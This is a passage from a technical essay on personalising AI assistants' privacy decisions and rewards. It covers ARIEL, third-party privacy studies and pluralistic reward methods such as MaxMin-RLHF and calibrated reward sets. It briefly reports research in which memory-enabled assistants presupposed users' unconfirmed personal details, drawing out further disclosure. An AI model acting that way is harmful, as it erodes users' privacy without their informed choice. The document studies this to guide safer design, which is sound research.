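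ARIEL is still useful for identifying when to ask the user. On the smart-speaker data, it left 1,190 requests to the user. The plain history prompt got only about 73% of these requests right, and they accounted for about half of its errors. Without ARIEL, GPT-5 missed most of these cases, answering "undetermined" only 79 times when given that option. If users always answered ARIEL's questions correctly, the overall error rate would fall from 13% to 6%.

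A developer could get nearly the same result by using ARIEL only to decide when to ask the user and the plain prompt for everything else. But users can trace each of ARIEL's own answers to particular past decisions and correct a mistaken ranking.

A system can also leave decisions to the user when the model's confidence is low. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an AI agent could use for various tasks, and tested predictions on 7,563 decisions from 181 of them. Their system gives a language model the person's past decisions, some background information and predictions based on similar users. Its accuracy was 85.1% across all requests, and 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests it predicted with the highest confidence.

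At that threshold, the user would have to decide roughly three in four requests. ARIEL with GPT-5 would ask the user about 24% of the smart-speaker requests and 47% of the education ones. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks, found that consulting the user raises pass rates, but that frequent consultation greatly reduces the agent's autonomy. If an agent asked a tenant to approve half the details in a letter, the tenant might reasonably prefer to write it without the agent.

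### Short histories and new users

Few people will have 60 relevant decisions on record when they start using an assistant. Flemings and colleagues cut the history to 20 decisions in a test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smart-speaker data. ARIEL's F1 fell by 3.4 points, while the F1 of the history prompt that allowed "undetermined" fell by 8.8.

But ARIEL also answered far fewer requests, because there were fewer past requests that differed from the new one in just one parameter. If each past decision had the same independent chance of settling a new request, cutting the history from 60 decisions to 20 would reduce the share ARIEL can answer from 76% to about 38%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how a system can keep a high F1 while leaving the user to decide most requests.

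ARIEL's tests didn't include people with no past decisions. Wu and colleagues' system predicted 66.9% of such people's decisions correctly from their demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. People in that study allowed 69% of requests, so always allowing access would have been slightly more accurate. But that policy would have shared everything people wanted to withhold, whereas the system allowed 31% of the requests they refused. The system's accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had a person's decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

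Adding predictions based on similar users' decisions raised accuracy only from 84.4% to 85.1% for people with a full history. These predictions were right 99.5% of the time for the fifth of users whom the system predicted best, but 89.5% for the fifth it predicted worst, and the language model tended to follow them even when they were wrong. The system was right only 63.6% of the time about whether people would share their employment details, which could include a salary. People were almost evenly split about sharing these details.

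Flemings and colleagues suggest asking new users a minimal set of questions, and ARIEL's rankings could help keep that set small. Suppose there are six levels of data, and a new user considers one recipient and one purpose. If the user's answers fit the ranking, there are seven possible limits, from sharing nothing to sharing everything, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right one. Other recipients would require more questions, and the ranking would have to come from general norms, which fit unusual users worst.

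*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) develops a more general way to choose questions for users without a history. Its tests didn't involve privacy decisions, and they used simulated users who cooperated to a fixed degree. The paper notes that real users may have noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences, so three questions may not be enough for many people.

### Contradictions and changes of mind

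Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten came from a wrong ranking, often because a value such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the history. In five cases, the model placed a value on the wrong level. The other five involved people whose decisions contradicted each other. One person had refused to share bank details with a finance app on their smart speaker for making transactions, then approved the same request when no purpose was given. ARIEL had sensibly predicted that they would refuse.

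Such a contradiction might be a slip or a real preference that the five parameters don't capture. A single slip can do more damage in ARIEL than in an average, because the rankings depend on past decisions. One careless approval for a neighbour could make neighbours look trustworthy in many other requests. Flemings and colleagues suggest that ARIEL could ask the user whenever the votes conflict, even if there is a majority. That would catch some of these errors, but the user would have to answer more questions.

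Some people's decisions make sense but are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues describe one user who was generally willing to share data about travel, health and their home, but not about their finances, shopping or social life. Their system predicted only 49% of this person's decisions correctly, apparently because it generalised from the areas where the person was willing to share to those where they weren't, and vice versa.

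Preferences also change, and ARIEL's vote gives an old decision as much weight as a new one. If a tenant approved five requests for their salary and then, after a case of identity fraud, refused two similar ones, ARIEL could still approve the next by five votes to two. Giving recent decisions more weight would help, but it would also amplify a recent mistake. Flemings and colleagues propose checking some automatic decisions with the user from time to time. Developers can't yet judge from this research how often to check, because both surveys were one-off questionnaires.

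The assistant's behaviour can cause such a change. Wu and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it had made a mistake. Decisions recorded before the mistake would make the user look more permissive than they are now.

### When the record feeds itself

A stored history could also influence what people disclose later. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied this with simulated users, each of whom had 24 personal attributes from US census data. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with an assistant. Only some assistants could consult summaries of earlier conversations, but the researchers kept summaries for all of them and tested how many attributes a model could infer from those summaries.

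By the end, access to memory had raised the share of correctly inferred attributes by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the assistant's model. The assistants brought up what they had recorded, often by assuming it was true. For example, an assistant might plan around a user's night shifts after the user had only hinted at them. The user then confirmed the detail or didn't correct it, and the next summary recorded it as more certain.

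To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed the assistants' mentions of some attributes for ten conversations. Users then disclosed the exact value of 37 in 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 in 1,000 of those left alone. That reduction is 2.3 times as large as each mention's effect on the user's next reply would predict, so earlier mentions must also have led to later ones. For all eight real people in a pilot, more attributes first became inferable with memory on than off, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

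Kaneko and colleagues studied conversations, not stored permission decisions, so their results don't show that ARIEL would make people share more. ARIEL's history consists of the user's own judgments, but a similar loop could arise if a developer saved ARIEL's automatic approvals as though the user had made them. For example, if a user approved sharing their salary with a landlord, ARIEL might then approve sharing it with a letting agent, and later with the same agent under weaker safeguards. Each step changes only one parameter, but the last request differs in two from anything the user approved. Developers can prevent this by basing new inferences only on the user's own decisions.

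Refusals can reveal information too. In simulations where users avoided stating their attributes, uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance 21% of the time and insured users 7%. After a refusal, the accuracy of the model's guesses rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users and fell from 90% to 71% for insured users, evidently because the model had started to treat refusal as a sign of being uninsured. A language model chose when the simulated users refused, so real people may refuse for different reasons.

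ARIEL's records would be revealing in the same way. If a tenant lets a landlord see everything except the reason for a gap in employment, anyone who reads the history has a clue about the reason. The rankings are even more sensitive, because they show what the user most wants to hide and whom they trust least. Kaneko and colleagues found that telling assistants not to mention or presuppose personal attributes reduced leakage to about the same level as without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in response quality that memory provided. That instruction wouldn't protect a permission history from someone who gained access to it.

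Keeping the history on the user's own device would reduce this risk. *CIDER* found that small models, which can run on such devices, are generally worse at predicting personal preferences, but ARIEL may make up for some of this gap. ARIEL scored 80.4 on the education requests it answered when it used the small Gemma 3 4B, compared with 84.8 when it used GPT-5. Learning from similar users is harder to combine with local storage because it normally requires collecting many people's decisions in one place.

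## Nine versions of one message: when the information is about someone else

ARIEL predicts what its user would decide, and a user-conditioned reward does much the same. But a user's emails and calendar also contain information about other people. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models protect such information, mentions a journalist who asked a chatbot for help with an article and gave it WhatsApp messages containing other people's details. A reward fitted to the journalist's choices would not capture whether those people minded.

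In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) had some participants judge messages as the sender, some as the recipient, and some as the subject, the person the message describes.

### Detail and identification

The researchers took 61 scenarios from PrivacyLens, the benchmark of leaks by AI agents. In each, someone shares information in a way that breaks a privacy norm, according to PrivacyLens. In 41 of them, the information is about someone other than the sender.

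For each scenario, a language model wrote nine versions of the message by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, a person tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a friend who survived partner violence. The least revealing version is "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one includes her name, her daily morning jog at the park, and the name of the place where she went to a support meeting.

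The 169 participants all lived in the United States, and each judged about ten scenarios. For each version, they answered yes or no when asked if they would be comfortable with someone sharing the information that way. Guo and colleagues call a person's nine answers for one scenario a privacy boundary, and they collected 1,681 of these. The public dataset, *CIDER*, leaves out one faulty scenario and has 1,650 boundaries from 60 scenarios. The table shows how often participants in this dataset accepted each version.

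| Level of detail | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.8% | 56.9% | 36.7% |
| Moderately detailed | 67.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Very detailed | 55.9% | 44.4% | 29.2% |

Identifying the person affects people's acceptance of a message more than adding detail does. People were more willing to accept a very detailed message about someone unidentifiable than a vague one that identified the person.

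These averages predict people's answers surprisingly well. A fixed rule that allows the five versions most people accept, regardless of the scenario or who is judging, would match about 62% of all the answers. In *CIDER*'s tests, GPT-5.4 did no better than this when it wasn't given a person's past answers.

The study may exaggerate the importance of both features. The researchers told participants to judge the messages by their detail and identifiers, checked that they understood, and highlighted the relevant words. In everyday life, people might pay more attention to why the sender is writing.

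### One participant's answers

Participant P134 imagined a friend's AI agent sending a message about P134's recent traumatic family crisis to another friend, who was competing with P134 for a job. Guo and colleagues print four of the message's nine versions. P134 accepted the two general ones and refused the two that gave more detail. A norm against passing on a friend's trauma would have ruled out all four.

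To train a reward model on these answers, a developer could assume that P134 prefers each accepted message to each refused one, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons. With all nine versions, a person who accepts k provides k × (9 − k) comparisons, which is at most 20.

Someone who gives the same answer for all nine versions provides no comparisons between them. Participants accepted every version in 15% of boundaries and refused every version in 13%, so this method would discard more than a quarter of the data, including some of the firmest refusals. The developer could add a tenth option, sending nothing, and rank it above the refused messages and below the accepted ones. That ranking suits a sender who has a reason to write, but it suits P134 less well, because a person can be comfortable with a vague message about their family and still prefer that no message be sent.

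The boundaries also test an assumption behind ARIEL, that someone who approves a detailed disclosure would approve a vaguer one. About 81% of boundaries fit this pattern, but that includes those with nine identical answers, which fit automatically. Among the rest, about a quarter don't fit. Some of these exceptions may be careless answers, but others may make sense, since a vague hint about a friend's "problems" can lead people to imagine something worse than the facts.

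### How much roles and AI senders matter

The next table shows how the odds that someone accepts a message change when it fully identifies the person it is about, compared with not identifying them. The percentages are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. For scale, an 88% fall in the odds would reduce a 70% chance of acceptance to roughly one in five.

| Who judges the message | Whose information it contains | Who sends it | Change in the odds |
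|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Someone else's | A person | −88% |
| Subject | Their own, shared by someone else | A person | −89% |
| Recipient | Someone else's | A person | −76% |
| Sender | Someone else's | An AI agent | −95% |
| Sender | Their own | A person | +19% (not significant) |
| Sender | Their own | An AI agent | −71% |

Recipients were less sensitive to names than senders and subjects were. When the information was the sender's own, recipients were also less sensitive to detail than senders were. Making a general message very detailed reduced the odds of acceptance by 64% for senders and 29% for recipients.

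Names had little effect when people shared their own information, partly because of the study's design. Messenger already shows who sent a message, so removing the name hides little. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

Guo and colleagues had expected subjects to be the most protective, since they suffer the harm, but found no significant difference between roles in overall acceptance. The odds that a subject accepted a message were 1.03 times the odds for a sender, but the margin of error runs from about 0.67 to 1.59, so subjects could be much stricter or more relaxed. Each participant kept one role throughout, so the study doesn't show how a person's answers change when the message is about them.

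Individuals can disagree a lot even when the averages are similar. Two people who judged the same scenario in the same role and condition gave the same answer 59% of the time. If people had answered at random according to the rates in the first table, they would have agreed 54% of the time. One person's answers to two different scenarios matched 64% of the time. So knowing who is answering seems to help predict an answer more than knowing the scenario does, though neither helps much.

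When an AI agent sent the message, people became more cautious about names in particular. They also agreed less with one another. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, fell from 0.43 to 0.31 among senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 among recipients. The drop among subjects, from 0.37 to 0.32, was not significant.

A developer who collects judgments about messages that people send without an assistant may therefore overestimate how willing they are to let an assistant use names, and how much they agree with each other. The questions in the assistant condition described it sharing the information "automatically", so participants may have objected to messages going out unchecked as much as to the use of AI.

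Participants also completed a 12-question scale measuring their general need for privacy. Like the Westin index, it did not significantly predict how much people would accept overall, but it predicted how they reacted to names. For a message about someone else, full identification reduced the odds of acceptance by about 92% among senders one standard deviation above the average need for privacy, and by 84% among those one standard deviation below it. A reward model could use such a score to decide how readily to name people, but the score would be of little help in deciding whether to write at all.

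### A friend's debts

Suppose a user is planning a holiday with friends. One of them, Daniel, has told the user in confidence that he owes £9,000 on credit cards and can't afford the trip. The user asks an assistant to explain Daniel's absence to the others. The assistant could write that Daniel can't come this year, that he can't afford it, or that he owes £9,000.

The user is happy to give the figure, which might persuade the group to choose a cheaper trip, but won't send the first message because it makes Daniel look uninterested. Daniel is comfortable only with the first message. Among these friends, it is normal to say that someone can't afford something but not to reveal what they owe.

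| Rule | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|
| Follow the user | Daniel owes £9,000 |
| Follow the subject | Daniel can't come this year |
| Require both to agree | Nothing |
| Follow the shared norm | Daniel can't afford it this year |

A personalised reward follows the user by default, and here that produces the worst leak. The problem would be unlikely to show up in the training data, because the user notices and complains when the assistant leaves out something useful, but Daniel may never find out that it revealed too much about him. *IDP-Bench* quotes earlier research on how other people can violate someone's privacy without that person noticing. A reward learned from users' corrections could therefore come to favour revealing more about everyone else.

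The size of the conflict is hard to estimate because Guo and colleagues didn't study pairs of friends. If senders and subjects agree as often as two people in the same role do, 59% of the time, and each accepts half of the messages, then subjects would refuse about 41% of the messages that senders accept. The share may be lower for real friends, who may know each other's wishes better.

Following Daniel's wishes protects the person with the most to lose, but the assistant usually doesn't know what they are. The user could ask him, which is often the decent thing to do. If Daniel's own assistant published a list of what he wants to hide, the list itself would reveal private information. And if the user had lent Daniel money and wanted a solicitor's advice on getting it back, Daniel shouldn't be able to forbid any mention of the debt.

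Requiring both people to agree is stricter than following either one, and under the same assumptions both would accept only about 30% of messages. This rule makes sense for information that belongs to two people, such as a couple's joint account. For a holiday email, it gives either person a veto, and the group may get no explanation.

With the shared norm, the assistant can reach a workable answer without knowing anything about Daniel in particular. Daniel still dislikes the message, but he could have expected a friend to send it. But the assistant needs to know the norm, and someone has to decide what counts as one.

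### Norms and vote counts

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that a developer who asks several hundred people which message they prefer is not measuring the norm. They reviewed nine projects that apply contextual integrity to language models and concluded that all nine used a stand-in for privacy norms, such as laws or survey answers. None tested whether the norms were legitimate.

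They start from the theory's claim that privacy has a social value, so a norm has to serve society and the purposes of its context as well as the people affected. Counting preferences gives some evidence about whether a norm serves the people affected, but little about whether it serves society or its context. Even if most patients objected to doctors reporting infectious diseases, the practice could still be right.

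In a rough application of the theory's test, the group might gain a cheaper holiday from hearing how much Daniel owes, while he would lose standing with his friends. Fairness matters too, since people in debt often face stigma that others don't. The purpose of the context probably counts most. People tell friends about money trouble because they expect the details to stay private. If assistants passed on whatever their users were comfortable sharing, confiding in anyone with an assistant would become riskier.

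Surveys can easily miss that last harm because each participant judges one message at a time, and one message does little damage to the general habit of confiding in friends. Each user might approve an exception for their own email and still be worse off if everyone did the same.

This objection applies both to an aggregated privacy reward such as PrivacyAlign's and to Guo and colleagues' evidence. PrivacyLens is one of the nine projects that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise, and its labels are the basis for calling these scenarios norm violations. *CIDER* compares GPT-5.4's personalised predictions with a "norm" that rejects all nine versions of every message. In 83% of cases, the predictions were at least as close to people's answers as this norm was. But few communities have a norm against saying that an unnamed friend is settling into a healthier routine. The comparison shows that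 a blanket ban matches people's answers poorly, which is weak evidence against following norms.

*CIDER* also compares the personalised predictions with the average answer of the other people who judged the same scenario under the same conditions. GPT-5.4's predictions were closer to the person's own answers in 68% of cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the group, because predicting the majority answer can give a smaller error than predicting the average. If 60% of people accept a message, the average of 0.6 is wrong by 0.4 for those who accept and by 0.6 for those who refuse, which gives a mean error of 0.48. Predicting "yes" for everyone would reduce the mean error to 0.40.

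### Whose norm?

Norms are disputed too. Some families expect to hear about a relative's debts because they would help pay them, while others would see the same message as a betrayal. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept this, and quote Nissenbaum's warning that norms can reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". At the Southeast Asian bank, most employees thought it unacceptable to ask someone about their salary. An assistant that enforced this norm would help keep employees from knowing what their colleagues earn, which may suit the employer more than the employees.

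Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that groups such as academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals deliberate to agree on norms. Deliberation can bring out reasons that a survey misses, such as the effect on people's willingness to confide. But experts also disagree, and if they settle a dispute by voting, they are again counting preferences, this time from a smaller and less typical group. People with debts would also want to help write the rule about debts.

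Their criticism is stronger against treating survey results as a justification than against using surveys at all. A norm depends partly on what people expect from one another, and researchers can hardly learn that without asking them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves call surveys a starting point. Surveys are a better starting point when they ask people to judge as subjects and recipients as well as senders, as Guo and colleagues did, because a reward trained only on what senders want would ignore the preferences of the people they write about.

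### What to personalise

The landlord's letter about the user's own salary is a good case for personalisation, since most of the harm from a mistake falls on the user. The assistant still has to learn what the user wants, and shouldn't assume that people are comfortable sharing their own information. In *CIDER*, GPT-5.4 made that mistake with a participant who imagined sharing details of their own investments and bank balances with coworkers. It predicted that the participant would accept all nine versions, but the participant refused every one.

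Information about other people needs a shared minimum of protection, which the user's preferences can raise but not lower. In the notation used earlier, the assistant would maximise r(x, y, u) only over responses y in a permitted set A(x), which depends on the situation but not on the user's preferences. In the holiday email, A(x) contains the first two messages. A user who likes to explain things gets the second, and a more discreet user gets the first. Adding Daniel's interests as another term in the reward would protect him less, because a strong enough user preference could outweigh them.

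The first table suggests where such a minimum might lie. Most people accepted even detailed messages about an unidentifiable person, though 44% refused them, and most refused even vague messages that fully identified someone. But a bare majority is a low standard when the people outvoted are the ones being described. Removing a name may also do little to hide someone's identity when everyone on the email knows who is missing from the trip.

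A shared minimum also needs exceptions for purposes that are accepted in the context, such as legal advice or an emergency. Daniel should be able to relax it by giving permission, but a model's prediction that he wouldn't mind shouldn't count as permission. Even with six of a person's past scenarios, GPT-5.4 was right only 69% of the time in the third of situations where people disagreed most, and an assistant would rarely have that much information about its user's friends.

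Many disclosures fall under both rules. If the tenant's letter gives a household income of £70,000 and the tenant's own salary of £42,000, the landlord can work out that the tenant's partner earns £28,000. The tenant can decide how much to reveal about their own pay, but the assistant should check that the partner has agreed before it sends both numbers.

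## Keeping several rewards: group, proportional and individual methods

A shared minimum can protect other people's information, but the assistant still has to decide what to do with the user's own information. In the 80/20 example, 80% of tenants want letter B, which withholds their salary, and 20% want letter A, which states it. Training on one pooled reward produced an assistant that withheld the salary in 99.5% of letters. Pluralistic reward methods represent the two preferences separately. Some learn a reward for each group, and others learn a distribution of rewards for the whole population. Related methods learn a reward for each user.

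### Finding the groups and helping the worst-off

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 as a remedy for the loss described in their impossibility result. Nobody has to say which group an annotator belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with a rough reward for each, and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward that makes that person's own choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.
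2. Refit each reward to the choices of the annotators in its group.

This only works if the records show which choices each person made, and if each person made several. With one choice each in the salary example, the groups would be those who chose A and those who chose B. They would contain 26% and 74% of annotators instead of 20% and 80%, and nearly a third of the smaller group would be people who wanted privacy but chose A by mistake. Sorting people by their more frequent answer would misplace about 3% of them with three similar choices per person, and about 1% with five.

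Chakraborty and colleagues tested the grouping on 60 annotators simulated with GPT-4, half with one preference and half with the opposite one. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right group. Real minorities are smaller and less consistent, so they would probably be harder to find.

The assistant's training then follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off do. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the assistant to increase that reward.

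The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B. The figures are averages over three pairs of opposing groups.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
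| One reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Each test used only 50 prompts, so a single result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But the second group did better under MaxMin in all three pairs, and the first group did no worse on average.

That is possible when one answer can please both groups. In the earlier film-review experiment, the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so MaxMin could produce reviews that were both positive and short.

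The two letters to the landlord have no such overlap. If each group's reward is 2.20 for its preferred letter and 0 for the other, and the assistant withholds the salary in a share p of letters, the majority's average reward is 2.20p and the minority's is 2.20(1 − p). The lower of these is highest when p is one half, so MaxMin states the salary in half the letters, whoever the user is. As a result, 50% of users get the letter they want, compared with 80% if the assistant always withheld the salary, and 40% of users have their salary disclosed against their wishes. MaxMin would do the same for a minority of 1%, because its result doesn't depend on the size of the groups.

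Even this result depends on where each group's scores are set to zero, which the data can't determine because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Suppose both groups' scores for letter B are 0. The majority then scores A at −2.20 and the minority scores it at +2.20. Stating the salary now always makes the majority the worst-off group, so MaxMin always withholds it. If A's score is 0 for both groups instead, MaxMin always states the salary. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model would remove the ambiguity, but with two exactly opposed groups the assistant would stay where it started, since any change hurts one of them.

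MaxMin is more useful if the assistant can write a third letter. If both groups scored a letter saying that the income covers the rent at 1.60, both would prefer it to an even mix of A and B, which averages 1.10 for each group.

### Scores with a spread

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need to know who made which choice. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of choosing A over B is:

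P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A second version assigns a probability to each score in a fixed list. In both versions, a wide range of scores is a sign of hidden context, such as who the annotator is. The researchers summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context.

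They tested the method on a chatbot dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without labels. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets. An r² of 0.53 can therefore come from data with one aim or two, depending on the version, so a developer could interpret r² only by comparing it across datasets.

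Using the spread can also make an assistant more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range and tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The second version of their method did so 32% of the time with average scores and 13% with the bottom 1%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

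In the salary example, this kind of caution doesn't favour either letter. Each is the wrong letter for at least a fifth of tenants, so the bottom 1% is about equally bad for both. The spread is also hard to learn from two letters. We know only that people choose B 74% of the time, which could mean either a small gap with a small spread or a large gap with a large spread. Comparisons with other letters would help to distinguish these.

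A developer could still treat a wide spread as a reason to ask the user. But the method also treats mistakes as hidden context, and it can't identify the people who disagree.

### Rewards that vote like the population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of complete rewards, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In practice, the goal is a small average squared difference between that weight and that share.

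They build the set one reward at a time. With only the two letters to the landlord, training would go roughly as follows:

1. The first reward trains on the share of votes for each letter. It scores B higher, so it counts as a vote for B, and the set predicts 100% support for B where the data show 74%.
2. The second reward trains on the remaining error of −26 percentage points, which pushes it to favour A.
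3. The algorithm resets the weights to fit the votes as closely as possible. Weights of 0.74 and 0.26 match them exactly.

With many prompts, each new reward concentrates on the comparisons that the current set gets most wrong.

The researchers built sets of up to eight rewards from Llama-3-8B on four datasets that averaged between 3.5 and 10 ratings per pair. One dataset used ratings from models instead of people. Two to four rewards were enough to match the votes better than any single reward could, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

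This comparison treats a single reward as one vote for the response it scores higher, so the single reward's squared error on the two letters is at least 0.26², or about 0.068. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward gives a probability as well as an order, and in this example it predicts the 74% exactly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the set predicts disagreement better than an ordinary reward model. The set's advantage is that each of its rewards represents a consistent view and can be used to train a separate assistant.

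The method needs several people to judge each pair, but each person can judge just one pair. Having few votes per pair adds noise, as it would with PrivacyAlign, where many pairs had two annotators. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise raises the expected error of every possible set by the same amount, so the best set remains the best if there are enough pairs.

A more serious problem for privacy is that anonymous votes don't show which votes came from the same person. Suppose that 20% of people would tell a landlord their salary and 20% would give a restaurant their phone number. If these are the same people, an accurate set has two rewards, one with a weight of 0.8 that withholds both and one with a weight of 0.2 that shares both. If they are different people, it has three rewards: one that withholds both, one that shares only salaries and one that shares only phone numbers. Both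 sets match every vote. If training finds the first set, a tenant who asks for an assistant that states their salary may get one that also gives out their phone number.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This could filter out malicious annotators, but a strict rule could also filter out a minority. On the two letters alone, the reward that favours A disagrees with 74% of choices and the one that favours B with 26%, so a rule against rewards with more than twice the lowest rate of disagreement would remove the one that favours A. The rule would be much less likely to filter out people who are unusual only about salaries if disagreement were measured over thousands of varied prompts.

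Once the set of rewards is finished, a developer can have the assistant show the user several drafts, pick the reward that best matches a preference the user has stated, or choose a reward at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend random choice mainly for creative work. It would work badly for the tenant, because only 64% of people would get the letter they want. If the assistant wrote to five landlords and chose a reward at random each time, there would be a 78% chance that at least one letter stated the salary.

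### Fitting many rankings into a few

Training a separate reward for everyone would cost too much, so any set of rewards has to be fairly small. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a small set can preserve. They assume that each of n people ranks all the responses and that a developer wants k rankings to represent them. Every n/k people who rank one response above another are entitled to one ranking that does the same. The 20% of tenants who want their salary stated are therefore guaranteed one reward in a set of five, but not in a set of four, where the threshold is 25%.

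The researchers prove that when k is at least 2 and there are at least k + 2 people, some collections of rankings make it impossible to meet these quotas for every pair of responses.

Their main example has four people, two output rankings and 24 responses. If all four people prefer one response to another, both output rankings must agree. If two or three do, at least one output ranking must. The responses form four loops of six, in which unanimous preferences alternate with ones that only two or three people share. No ranking can satisfy every preference in a loop, because it would have to put a response above itself. If one ranking satisfied none of a loop's partly shared preferences, the other would have to satisfy them all, which is impossible. Each ranking must therefore satisfy at least one of them in every loop. But further unanimous preferences connect the loops, and a ranking that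 satisfied those too would again have to put a response above itself, so no pair of rankings meets both requirements.

This limit applies to perfect representation, and small sets can still be useful. A computer search found that two output rankings could always meet the quotas for four people and up to seven responses. Two other kinds of proportionality are always possible. One preserves how often each response appears near the top of people's rankings, and the other gives a fair share of the output to groups who agree on which responses are best. Pairwise calibrated rewards also avoid the impossibility, because they allow a small average error. The number of rewards they need grows at most in proportion to one over that error.

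All three kinds of proportionality are possible together when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the responses lie along a line and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences about letters to a landlord may often fit this pattern, with the letters ranging from no mention of money to the exact salary. They don't fit it when a tenant thinks a vague line about income looks evasive and would rather give the figure or say nothing.

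### Giving each first choice its share

Kim and colleagues skip the set of rewards and calculate directly how often the assistant should give each response. For each response y, they find its worst result against any other:

u(y) = the lowest share of people who prefer y to another response

No more than u(y) of people can have y as their first choice, because anyone who does would prefer it in every comparison. The assistant then gives each response in proportion to u(y):

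π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

For the two letters, u is 0.74 for B and 0.26 for A, so the assistant withholds the salary 74% of the time.

The method satisfies four axioms. Two are standard in social choice theory: moving a response up people's rankings never makes it less likely, and if everyone prefers one response to another, the method favours the first. Of the two new axioms, population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some fraction α of the share of people who like it best. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much a group can gain by lying. A group with a share w of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2, which is 60% for a group that makes up 20% of people.

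The earlier example with three letters shows the effect of both. Kim and colleagues' formula gives 60% to the exact-salary letter and 40% to the letter saying that the income covers the rent, matching the shares of people who like each best. Training on the pooled reward produced the rent letter 82% of the time. The 60% could make their favourite win the Borda count by pretending to like the rent letter least, but the same tactic would now cut their favourite's share to 43%.

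The formula is less accurate when people's first choices can't be worked out from their pairwise choices. In the earlier example, half the population ranks the three letters in one order and half in the reverse order, so every comparison is a tie and each letter gets a third. The middle letter is nobody's favourite, and the other two get only two-thirds of their fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible responses, no method based on pairwise choices can guarantee more than 2/M of a fair share in every population. This limit is two-thirds for three letters and 2% for a hundred.

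In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the least-represented group received 49% of its proportional share under the new method and nothing under ordinary RLHF. But people preferred the method's recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Developers can use a sharpness setting to trade off proportional representation against how often people prefer the recommendation. At a setting of 10, the assistant would withhold the salary in 99.7% of letters, so the minority would get almost nothing.

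Results with language models were weaker. In one experiment, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the least-represented group got 9% of its share. When the groups wanted answers at different levels of expertise, the least-represented group got 14%, hardly more than the 13% it got with direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains an assistant on choices without a separate reward model. When the groups had different preferences about style, it got 50%, compared with 38% with direct preference optimisation.

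### The value of a second answer

The calibrated and proportional methods both reproduce the 74/26 split in choices, although the real split between the groups is 80/20. With one anonymous choice per person, no method could correct this, because very different populations produce the same votes. Research surveyed by Halpern and colleagues shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, two choices per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of types in a population.

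The table shows why by comparing three populations that all choose B 74% of the time. In each population, every person chooses between the two letters on two separate occasions.

| Population | B twice | One of each | A twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm groups of 74% and 26%, no slips | 74% | 0% | 26% |
| Groups of 80% and 20%, with 10% slips | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Everyone wavers, choosing B 74% of the time | 55% | 38% | 7% |

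A developer who saw the middle row could work out the size of the groups and how often people slip, but two noisy answers may still leave it unclear which group a particular person is in. The second question should probably be a close variant of the first, since people might remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

### One person's reward from shared parts

Other methods give each user a personal reward without training a separate model for everyone. In the simplest form:

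r_u(x, y) = w_u · f(x, y)

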